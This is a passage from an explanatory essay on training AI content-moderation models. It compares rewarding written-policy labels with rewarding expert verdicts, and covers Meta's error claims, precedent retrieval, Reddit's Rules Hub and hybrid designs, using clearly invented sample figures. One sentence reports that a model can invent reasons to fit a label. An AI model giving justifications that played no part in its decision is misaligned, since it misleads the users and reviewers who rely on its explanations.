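|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | the coded offer of medicines | add the account's sales history, or drop the post | supply the history, or send such posts to people |
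| Ambiguity | a news report on a positive Taliban announcement | get a ruling and relabel, and leave the post out until then | accept either verdict when scoring, and clarify the rule |
| Model error | removing a question about which pharmacy has insulin | correct the text label | train on more posts of this kind |
| Reviewer error | removing a question about discussing Adderall with a doctor | correct the expert label and check similar decisions | correct the reference label and rescore |
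| Unwritten norm | the hospital's appeal for insulin | keep both labels and the expert's reason | write the exception into the policy if possible, and report these posts separately |

Suppose the platform sorts the 60 disputed posts in its sample and gets these invented results:

| Cause | Only the text label said remove | Only the expert label said remove | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 4 | 10 | 14 |
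| Ambiguity | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Model error in the text label | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Reviewer error | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Unwritten norm | 16 | 4 | 20 |

Correcting the errors and adding the missing context settles 28 disputes. The labels then match on 968 posts and kappa rises from 0.63 to 0.81, without anyone changing the policy or overruling an expert's considered judgment. Clear rulings on the ambiguous posts would settle 12 more. Only the remaining 20 posts, 2% of the sample, require the platform to choose between the written policy and the experts' decisions.

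A model like Reddit's auditor could speed up the second step. The platform should ask it about "remove" and "keep" in separate runs, repeat each run several times, and send any post whose answers vary to a person. Someone should also check some posts where the labels match. Reddit's auditor rejected about 6% of all decisions even though the model and the moderator had agreed on them. Checking only disagreements would miss any shared mistakes among these.

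### By which standard did Meta count mistakes?

Meta has published error figures for its new AI moderators without explaining how it decided what counted as an error. In March 2026, Meta said it would deploy the systems over the next few years, after they had consistently outperformed its current methods, and that its Community Standards would stay the same. It reported that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the systems caught twice as much violating content as review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes.

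According to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, the Financial Times reported in June that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and Meta was by then aiming to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Meta told the newspaper that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. In The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, an insider complains that the models still removed harmless content and had too little oversight.

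On November 25, the Guardian published similar complaints from several Meta employees. According to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026), they said the systems often misunderstood context, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said that users now found it much harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision. In its reply, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), Meta cited "the latest tests" but gave the same 13% and 10% as in June. Infobae points out that the available accounts don't define an error or name the languages tested, and that nobody outside Meta has verified the figures.

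Meta could have measured moderation accuracy against at least three standards: the past reviewer decisions on which it reportedly trains its models, the verdicts of its most experienced reviewers, or its written policy. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that, to produce its public accuracy figures, people relabel a sample of removed posts "according to our policies", sometimes with a second person and a tiebreaker. Meta's *False Positive Volume* likewise defines a wrongful removal as one where the content complied with the Community Standards.

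It seems most likely that the 13% was measured against experienced reviewers' decisions, since Meta compares its models with those reviewers before deployment, but Meta hasn't confirmed this. Even if it did, we still wouldn't know how the reviewers judged posts. Removing a post like the hospital's appeal would count as correct if they followed the text strictly, but as a mistake if they also considered the spirit of the policy, which Meta has said can make a post non-violating.

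The choice can make the whole improvement disappear. Suppose a model and a human team each review the invented sample of 1,000 posts:

| | Human team | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on the 940 undisputed posts | 6 | 4 |
| Disputed posts decided as the experts would | 24 | 22 |
| Disputed posts decided as the text requires | 36 | 38 |
| Total mistakes against the text labels | 30 | 26 |
| Total mistakes against the expert labels | 42 | 42 |

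The model makes 13% fewer mistakes than the team when scored against the written policy, but exactly as many when scored against the experts' decisions. Meta's real numbers could favor the model under both standards, but a single percentage can't show that.

Meta's regular reports give some evidence against a general collapse in accuracy. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. Precision on Instagram appears to have improved as language models took over more of the work.

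Meta estimated that about one in eleven Facebook removals was still wrong. If human reviewers had been wrong that often, making 13% fewer mistakes would be a modest gain, reducing wrongful removals from 9 to about 7.8 per 100 removals. Even small error rates affect many people at Meta's scale. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in the third quarter of 2025, but 0.1% of every 100 billion posts is 100 million.

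These averages could also hide worse results in particular languages or on borderline content, where the employees say the problems are. The measurements also depend partly on how Meta trains the people who label its samples. For each of the last two quarters of 2025, Meta reported apparent increases in violating content that it attributed largely or wholly to changes in reviewer training and workflows. Those figures measured how common violations were, not precision, but they show that changes in labeling can alter a result even when what users post stays the same.

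Language models may now also affect the measurements. Meta credits them with reducing the share of Facebook views of adult nudity and sexual activity from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between late 2025 and mid-2026. The drop supports Meta's claim that it is finding more violations. But Meta had said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that upcoming reports would use AI tools to help measure such content. If a model that misses a certain kind of post also helps with the measurement, the improvement may look larger than it is.

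Outside complaints can't establish the error rate either. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks digital censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Infobae cautions that these cases don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. Users may also have become more likely to report problems to the group.

Some of the best-known failures had little to do with reading content policies. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its security systems had reacted to a software tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. In Brazil, Meta's automatic translation changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about a presidential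 candidate. These incidents show that Meta's automation can fail at important moments, but not whether its language models apply the Community Standards correctly.

To test the employees' complaints, Meta could take a random sample of its models' decisions in each language, label the posts under both the written policy and expert reviewers' judgment, and sort the disagreements. The last step of the sorting needs experienced people who can tell an unwritten norm from a colleague's mistake. Meta said in March that it planned to strengthen its specialized team with expertise in applying its policies. By November, according to Harrison Dupré, employees were describing moderation teams with as little as half their former staff, and one said that some teams they had tried to contact no longer existed.

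## Deciding which standard to reward, and ways to combine them

After a platform has corrected its labelling errors and supplied missing context, it still has some posts on which the policy clearly requires one verdict and the experts have good reasons for the other. There were 20 such posts in the invented sample of 1,000. The platform has to choose one answer to reward for each of them. It can favor the written policy or the experts, or it can design the system so that each standard applies where it works best.

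### The case for the written policy

Users can read a policy before they post. A trade unionist in Colombo could have looked up Meta's ban on asking for medicines, but not the allowance that suspended the ban. If a model learns unwritten exceptions from experts, users have to guess what they are.

A written rule also makes decisions easier to explain and appeal. If the model removes a post because of a particular line of the policy, the user can argue that the line doesn't apply, and whoever hears the appeal can check. A user whose post was removed because it conflicted with an expert's sense of the rule's purpose has much less to argue with. Clear wording helps a platform treat similar posts alike, but when the wording is vague, even people who read it literally will disagree.

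When the policy changes, a model that follows the text in its prompt can change with it. Palla and colleagues point out that relabelling old training data after a revision is often impractical, so a model trained on past decisions may keep enforcing the old rules. They also cite research in which switching from paragraphs to bullet points substantially changed models' results. An edit can therefore change verdicts unintentionally, so the platform should rerun its tests after each edit.

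Unwritten standards can also hide bias. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) looked for the criteria behind past comment removals on Reddit. In r/Games, a forum about video games, moderators were unusually likely to remove comments that named certain games and companies, often because the comments criticized the companies. The researchers suppose the moderators thought these comments added nothing to the discussion. That may be so, but many players would object to a published rule against criticizing game companies, and they can't object to one they don't know about.

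### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) turns some of these arguments into legal duties. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, Article 14 requires a platform to publish its terms and conditions, including its rules on content, in "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous language", and to tell users about significant changes. Article 17 requires the platform to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends a user, for breaking those terms. The statement must identify the term and explain why the content broke it.

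A platform could write such a statement for the coded offer of medicines, because the rule bans offers and the account's history shows that the post is an offer. Meta would have had more trouble writing one for the child-marriage video, which its experts removed as "support" although no rule mentioned support. For removals, the Act is therefore a reason to reward following the written policy, and specifically the published part of it, because a verdict based on confidential guidelines, such as Meta's list of high-risk targets for threats, is also hard to explain by pointing to a public term.

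But Article 14 also requires platforms to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with regard for users' fundamental rights. *Using terms and conditions to apply fundamental rights to content moderation* concludes that this could in principle bring those rights into disputes between platforms and users, if regulators and courts apply the article in line with international and European human rights standards. Removing a hospital's appeal during an insulin shortage would follow the rule's wording but could be disproportionate.

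Article 17 requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict a post, but not when they leave it up. This makes unwritten prohibitions harder to enforce under the Act than unwritten exceptions are to allow. The Act doesn't specify whether to train a model on the written policy or on reviewers' decisions, but in either case the platform must be able to give the required reasons for the model's restrictions.

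### The case for the experts

A model that applies a bad rule accurately will make the same bad decision on every similar post. Drug dealers can also read the policy. If it bans offers of "pills, tablets and capsules", they can advertise "sweets" instead. A reviewer who knows the trade will recognize the offer long before anyone updates the list. The platform wrote the rule to stop unsafe dealing, so it has little reason to prefer the wording over the reviewer's decision when the wording fails to do that.

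Defenders of the text reply that the platform should write its intent down. Adding the line "appeals by hospitals are allowed" fixes the insulin case. The experts can answer that no list of exceptions is ever complete. The next appeal may come from a village clinic, a relief group without a medical license, or a nurse passing on her hospital's request from a personal account. The platform could instead allow "appeals for institutions that can store medicines safely", which covers more of these cases, but someone must then judge which institutions can, so the policy still depends on discretion.

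An incomplete list of exceptions is still better than none, and the platform can add to it as cases arise. But the first person to post each new kind of case is judged under the old rule. Someone whose joke was misread by a filter may be able to wait a week for a better rule, but a hospital running out of insulin can't. The argument for rewarding experts' decisions is therefore strongest when following the written policy would cause serious harm before anyone can change it. If the platform wants to punish someone for breaking an unwritten rule that they could have obeyed had it been written down, the argument for rewarding the written policy is strongest.

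### Huang's argument from legitimacy

Both sides assume that a disputed post has a correct label, but Huang's *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that many don't. The paper draws on legal theory to separate easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, the answer is obvious, and users are entitled to an accurate, fast and transparent decision. A case can be hard because the facts are complicated, the rule is vague, several rules apply, or a rule's wording contradicts its purpose, as in the hospital's appeal.

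Reasonable people will continue to disagree about hard cases, so a model's "accuracy" on them is just its agreement with whoever supplied the labels. Judges disagree too, and by Huang's count, 26 of the US Supreme Court's 43 free speech decisions in the 20 years to June 2024 included dissents. In hard cases, Huang thinks a platform should aim for legitimacy, meaning that people have grounds to accept the decision even if they would have decided differently. This requires a reasoned justification and a fair chance for users to comment and appeal. Huang would leave hard cases to expert moderators and use language models to identify them, gather context, draft explanations and help users take part.

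Huang's argument is a good reason not to treat every expert verdict as a fact. But Huang goes too far in calling accuracy irrelevant to hard cases, because some posts seem hard only because information is missing. The reviewers who removed the Argentine poem were wrong, and a fairer hearing would have helped mainly by showing someone the rest of the poem.

Huang cites research in which users found language models' explanations convincing, but Meta's experiments showed that a model can invent reasons to fit a label. A platform could therefore persuade users to accept a decision by giving a reason that played no part in it.

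A legitimate process also doesn't determine the training label, since a panel that hears the hospital's side still has to decide whether to keep or remove the post. So a platform shouldn't treat decisions on contested posts as ordinary rewards and then automate those cases. Huang's other objection, that language models are too slow and expensive for easy cases, is weaker now that Meta uses them so widely.

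### Rewarding the text while experts edit it

One way to combine the standards is to train only on text labels and have experts change the policy when they dislike its results. For example, an expert who would keep the hospital's appeal adds an exception to the rule. The post's text label becomes "keep", and the post returns to the training set with the rule's new wording. The reward then never contradicts the prompt, so GRPO doesn't reward the model for misreading the rule.

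The experts have to review posts that the model decided correctly under the policy, because that is how they find bad rules. After each policy edit, someone must relabel the affected posts and rerun the tests. In Europe, the platform may also have to notify users of the change.

Models may also apply the policy less well as it grows. Palla and colleagues cite a study in which models' performance dropped well before the input reached its maximum length, and Huang cites another in which giving a model several policies at once lowered accuracy and raised costs. More detail doesn't guarantee a better rule, as Cisco's harassment definition showed. Because the platform edits the policy after bad decisions have been made, it needs a quick appeals process for the people affected in the meantime.

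### Adding the expert's reason to the prompt

A platform can safely reward the expert's verdict if the prompt contains enough information to reach it honestly. For the hospital's appeal, it could add the expert's reason below the rule: "This rule exists to stop unsafe dealing. Institutions that can check and store donated medicines may ask for them." A model that reads the whole prompt correctly could then answer "keep", so training would no longer have to reward a misreading.

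An expert can write a reason for a training post, but the model won't have one when it reviews a new post on its own. If reasons appear in training only beside posts that experts kept, the model can also learn the shortcut of keeping any post that comes with a reason.

The platform can avoid both problems by writing each reason as a general statement and including it with every post under that rule, during training and afterward. The training set should contain posts that the reason doesn't excuse, such as a private person's request for the same insulin. This is close to editing the policy, but the added text can state a purpose without listing every exception. The model must then apply that purpose to new cases, and may apply it more broadly than the experts would. No published study appears to have tested this design for moderation.

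Writing the reasons takes fairly little time if experts do it only where they depart from the written policy. Checking that each reason isn't too broad takes longer, because somebody has to find or invent posts that should get the opposite verdict.

### Using past decisions as precedents

Courts often settle unclear cases by comparing them with earlier ones. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) adapts this method for people and language models. Software finds past cases that resemble the new post, and the decision-maker marks each as a precedent or as not applicable. The decisions in the chosen precedents then determine the verdict, which makes those precedents binding.

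Suppose a children's clinic asks for donated asthma inhalers. The invented platform retrieves the following cases:

| Past case | Past decision | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's appeal for insulin | keep | yes |
| Charity clinic's appeal for antibiotics | keep | yes |
| Private person's request for insulin | remove | no, nobody can check how it will be stored |
| Advertisement for inhalers | remove | no, the clinic isn't selling |
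| Question about which pharmacy has insulin | keep | no, the writer wasn't asking for donations |

Both applicable precedents were "keep", so the clinic's post stays up even though the rule has no exception for clinics.

Chen and Zhang compared this method with giving people or models written rules. They used comments from three subreddits and toxicity ratings from two groups, people who had seen toxic content and people who had also been targeted by it. The table shows how much more accurate decisions were with precedents than with rules, in percentage points.

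| Group | People deciding | Language model deciding |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic content | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |

These are large gains, but the test favored precedents. It counted a verdict as correct if it matched the group's own past decision or rating, and the precedents came from the same data. The written rules would have done better if the researchers had scored verdicts against labels based on a careful reading of those rules. The participants were community members and crowd workers, so the study doesn't show how well policy experts would do with precedents.

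Making the precedents binding seemed to matter. In four of the five groups, people who saw the similar cases but decided freely were not detectably more accurate than people with written rules. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, they were 20 points more accurate, while binding precedents brought no clear improvement. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's tolerance for ambiguous posts may explain the difference. They didn't test non-binding precedents with language models.

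Precedents can also help a platform respond to new tricks. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves examples, adds reasoning to them, and gives them to a language model. The paper reports that Google can use it to enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days. On the invented platform, an expert's decision about one coded offer could affect how the next similar post is moderated, without retraining.

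The main drawback is the extra computing. Chen and Zhang's model considered 15 past cases for each post, one at a time, so it ran 15 times while the rule-based version ran once. Retrieving fewer cases takes less computing, but accuracy was less predictable with only one or three.

The library also needs maintenance. Decisions made under Meta's Sri Lankan allowance would have been bad precedents after November 2022, so each case should list the policy version it was decided under and, for a temporary exception, the date the exception ends. Software that searches for similar wording may also match a fake clinic's appeal with a real hospital's. Users can't predict decisions from precedents they can't see, but publishing other people's removed posts raises privacy problems.

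### Extracting criteria from past removals

If moderators can't list their unwritten criteria, a platform can try to infer them from what they removed. Kim and colleagues trained a separate model for each of dozens of subreddits, using comments from 2016 and 2017. During training, the software cut each comment into a random fragment and the remaining words, scored the two parts separately, and added the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment:

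P(removed | comment) = softmax(score of fragment + score of the rest)

Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Because the model learns to score fragments, it can then score a short phrase by itself:

P(removed | phrase) = softmax(score of phrase)

The researchers compared each phrase's scores across subreddits to see what each community was unusually strict about. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" and "thinking about starting" scored high. These phrases probably came from people asking about their own teams, and the subreddit banned separate threads about a single user's team. The data didn't show which thread a comment came from, so the researchers couldn't check whether these comments had broken that rule.

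The models reproduced past removals well, with an average F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for ChatGPT given only the subreddit's name. Adding the official rules lowered ChatGPT's score slightly, to 0.68. Kim and colleagues think the rules added little because ChatGPT already recognized common violations such as hate speech and spam, while the communities' more specific criteria weren't in the rules. But some of the difference could also come from the prompts, since ChatGPT had to judge whether moderators would delete the comment in one and whether the rules prohibited it in the other. In r/fantasyfootball, the rules raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, although a conventional classifier trained on the subreddit's past removals reached 0.82.

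A pattern in past removals isn't necessarily a criterion that moderators would endorse. The researchers generated 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticizing anyone, and 16 of 60 models predicted that moderators would remove all 50. As support, the paper points out that in 16% of subreddits, more than 90% of the comments mentioning "mod" had been removed. But the data contained equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, whereas moderators normally remove only about 5%. Adjusting for this, a 90% removal rate in the data corresponds to about 32% in ordinary traffic:

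(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

That is still high, but it doesn't show that these communities banned nearly every mention of moderators. A platform that trained directly on such data could produce an AI moderator much harsher than the people it was copying.

Extraction is therefore most useful for suggesting questions to ask the experts. They might confirm the pattern in r/fantasyfootball and add an example to the rule, but decide that the r/Games pattern reflects a habit they should drop. Training one of these models took less than two hours on a single graphics card, but the method needs thousands of past removals per community and misses any criterion that depends on the conversation or the account's history.

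### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit now offers Rules Hub, a tool announced in August 2026 that uses language models to judge whether a post matches the intent of a community's rule, without first collecting expert decisions. It is meant to take over enforcement from Automoderator, which mostly looks for words and patterns that moderators specify. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, called the old tool "heavily dependent on brittle keyword matching", according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules*.

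Reddit moderators write the rules in ordinary prose and choose which ones an AI model enforces. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that moderators can have the model send suspected violations to their review queue, filter them, or remove them automatically. They can try a rule on older posts before enforcing it and inspect logs of the model's actions. Reddit tested the tool with more than 700 communities, then opened it to new ones, and plans a wider release later in 2026.

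The "intent" here is whatever the model infers from the text. That can fix a keyword filter's obvious mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that moderators never wrote down. A model wouldn't know from a ban on self-promotion that a community allows it on Fridays. It might infer that the medicines rule is meant to stop dealing and keep the hospital's appeal, or that the rule is meant to stop people from using badly stored drugs and remove the appeal. Palla and colleagues note more generally that when a policy goes straight into a prompt, the prompt has to contain all the policy's nuances, because there are no labelled examples to convey the rest. Testing the model on older posts helps, since moderators can compare its verdicts with their own and rewrite the rule.

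Some moderators object that Rules Hub covers too little. Scott's newsletter article *Reddit mods* quotes one who wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing Automod, though that remains the goal. The two-of-eight count may not hold in other communities, but Reddit has also said that Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated ones. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Reddit won't change existing enforcement until it has tested replacements with moderators.

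A Vietnamese news report, *Reddit trao quyền cho AI tự xóa bài vi phạm nội quy*, describes the reception as mixed and says many teams use the model only to flag posts that they then check themselves. It doesn't name any of those moderators. Flagging is a sensible way to start, because if the model misjudges a rule's intent, a moderator loses some time but the user's post stays up.

### Sending disputed posts to people

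A platform can also train one model on each kind of label and have people review the posts on which the two disagree. If both models in the invented example were perfect, they would disagree on 60 posts in 1,000, or 60,000 a day on a platform with a million daily posts. Huang says an ordinary reviewer typically spends 10 to 30 seconds on a post. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the disputed posts would take 500 hours a day, and policy experts would need longer. Huang suggests limiting costs by screening only posts that users have appealed or that older software has marked as uncertain.

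This system fails unless the posts reach someone who is allowed to consider the policy's purpose. A frontline reviewer told to follow the wording will return the text label, so the platform will have paid for a verdict it already had. Reviewers may also defer to the model, so they should decide before they see its verdict.

Both models can misjudge the same post, so experts still need to review a random sample of the posts where the models agree.

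### Letting purpose spare a post but not condemn it

Another design allows removal only if the policy's text prohibits the post and the rule's purpose doesn't provide a good reason to keep it. Experts can then save the hospital's appeal from removal, but they can't remove a post that the policy allows. Meta made a similar distinction when it removed the beautician's video but gave her no strike.

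In the invented sample of 1,000 posts, a system that removed only the posts labeled for removal under both standards would remove 60. Against the expert labels, its precision would be 100%, its recall 75% and its F1 0.86, compared with an F1 of 0.67 for a system that followed the policy text perfectly. The first system would keep the 40 posts that only the policy text would have removed, and miss the 20 that only the experts would remove.

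For half of those 20 posts, the problem was missing context, so a text-based model might catch them if it could see the account's history. Only four depended on an unwritten norm, and the policy team can write a new rule for posts like those.

The platform can split this system into two stages. A model trained on text labels flags 100 of the 1,000 posts, and a second model or a person looks for reasons to allow them. Only a tenth of the posts need the second check, and the first model never receives a reward that contradicts its prompt.

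Sparing posts can still harm people, such as when a threat or a dangerous sale stays up. Experts may also be more willing to spare posts by people whose language and circumstances they understand. Huang argues that a system with 99.99% accuracy would still be worrying if most of its errors fell on minorities. The platform should therefore compare how often it spares posts in different languages and from different groups.

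The restriction is also hard to defend when a post that no rule covers could get someone killed. In an emergency, an escalation team could hide the post without penalizing the account while the platform decides whether to write a new rule. Hiding the post would still need a public justification in Europe, so it should be rare.

### A choice for each kind of decision

A platform can use different standards for different decisions. The choices below are inferred from the arguments and evidence above, and no published study appears to have compared all these designs on the same platform. If a decision fits more than one row, the platform should follow the row with the strictest conditions for penalizing the user.

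| Kind of decision | What to reward | What experts may do |
|---|---|---|
| Large platform, common harm, removal or demotion of one post | text labels, with account history where the rule depends on it | spare posts for a recorded reason, and write recurring exceptions into the policy |
| Large platform, severe harm such as a threat to life | text labels, with uncertain posts going to people quickly | hide a post that the text allows while the policy team considers a new rule |
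| Any platform, strike or account suspension | text labels only, with a person confirming the decision | reduce or cancel the penalty, but not add one |
| Advertising or sales, with evasion that changes quickly | text labels, plus recent precedents with end dates | decide the first cases of each new trick and update the policy |
| Small volunteer community, removals that moderators can easily reverse | moderators' decisions, used as precedents | run the model as a flagging tool first, and write down exceptions that newcomers often miss |
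| A rule that no wording can settle, such as one on political slogans | neither standard for automatic removal | decide case by case, with published reasons and an appeal |
| Sending a post for review while it stays up | expert labels, with their reasons and context | look for any sign of harm, since a false alarm costs only reviewers' time |
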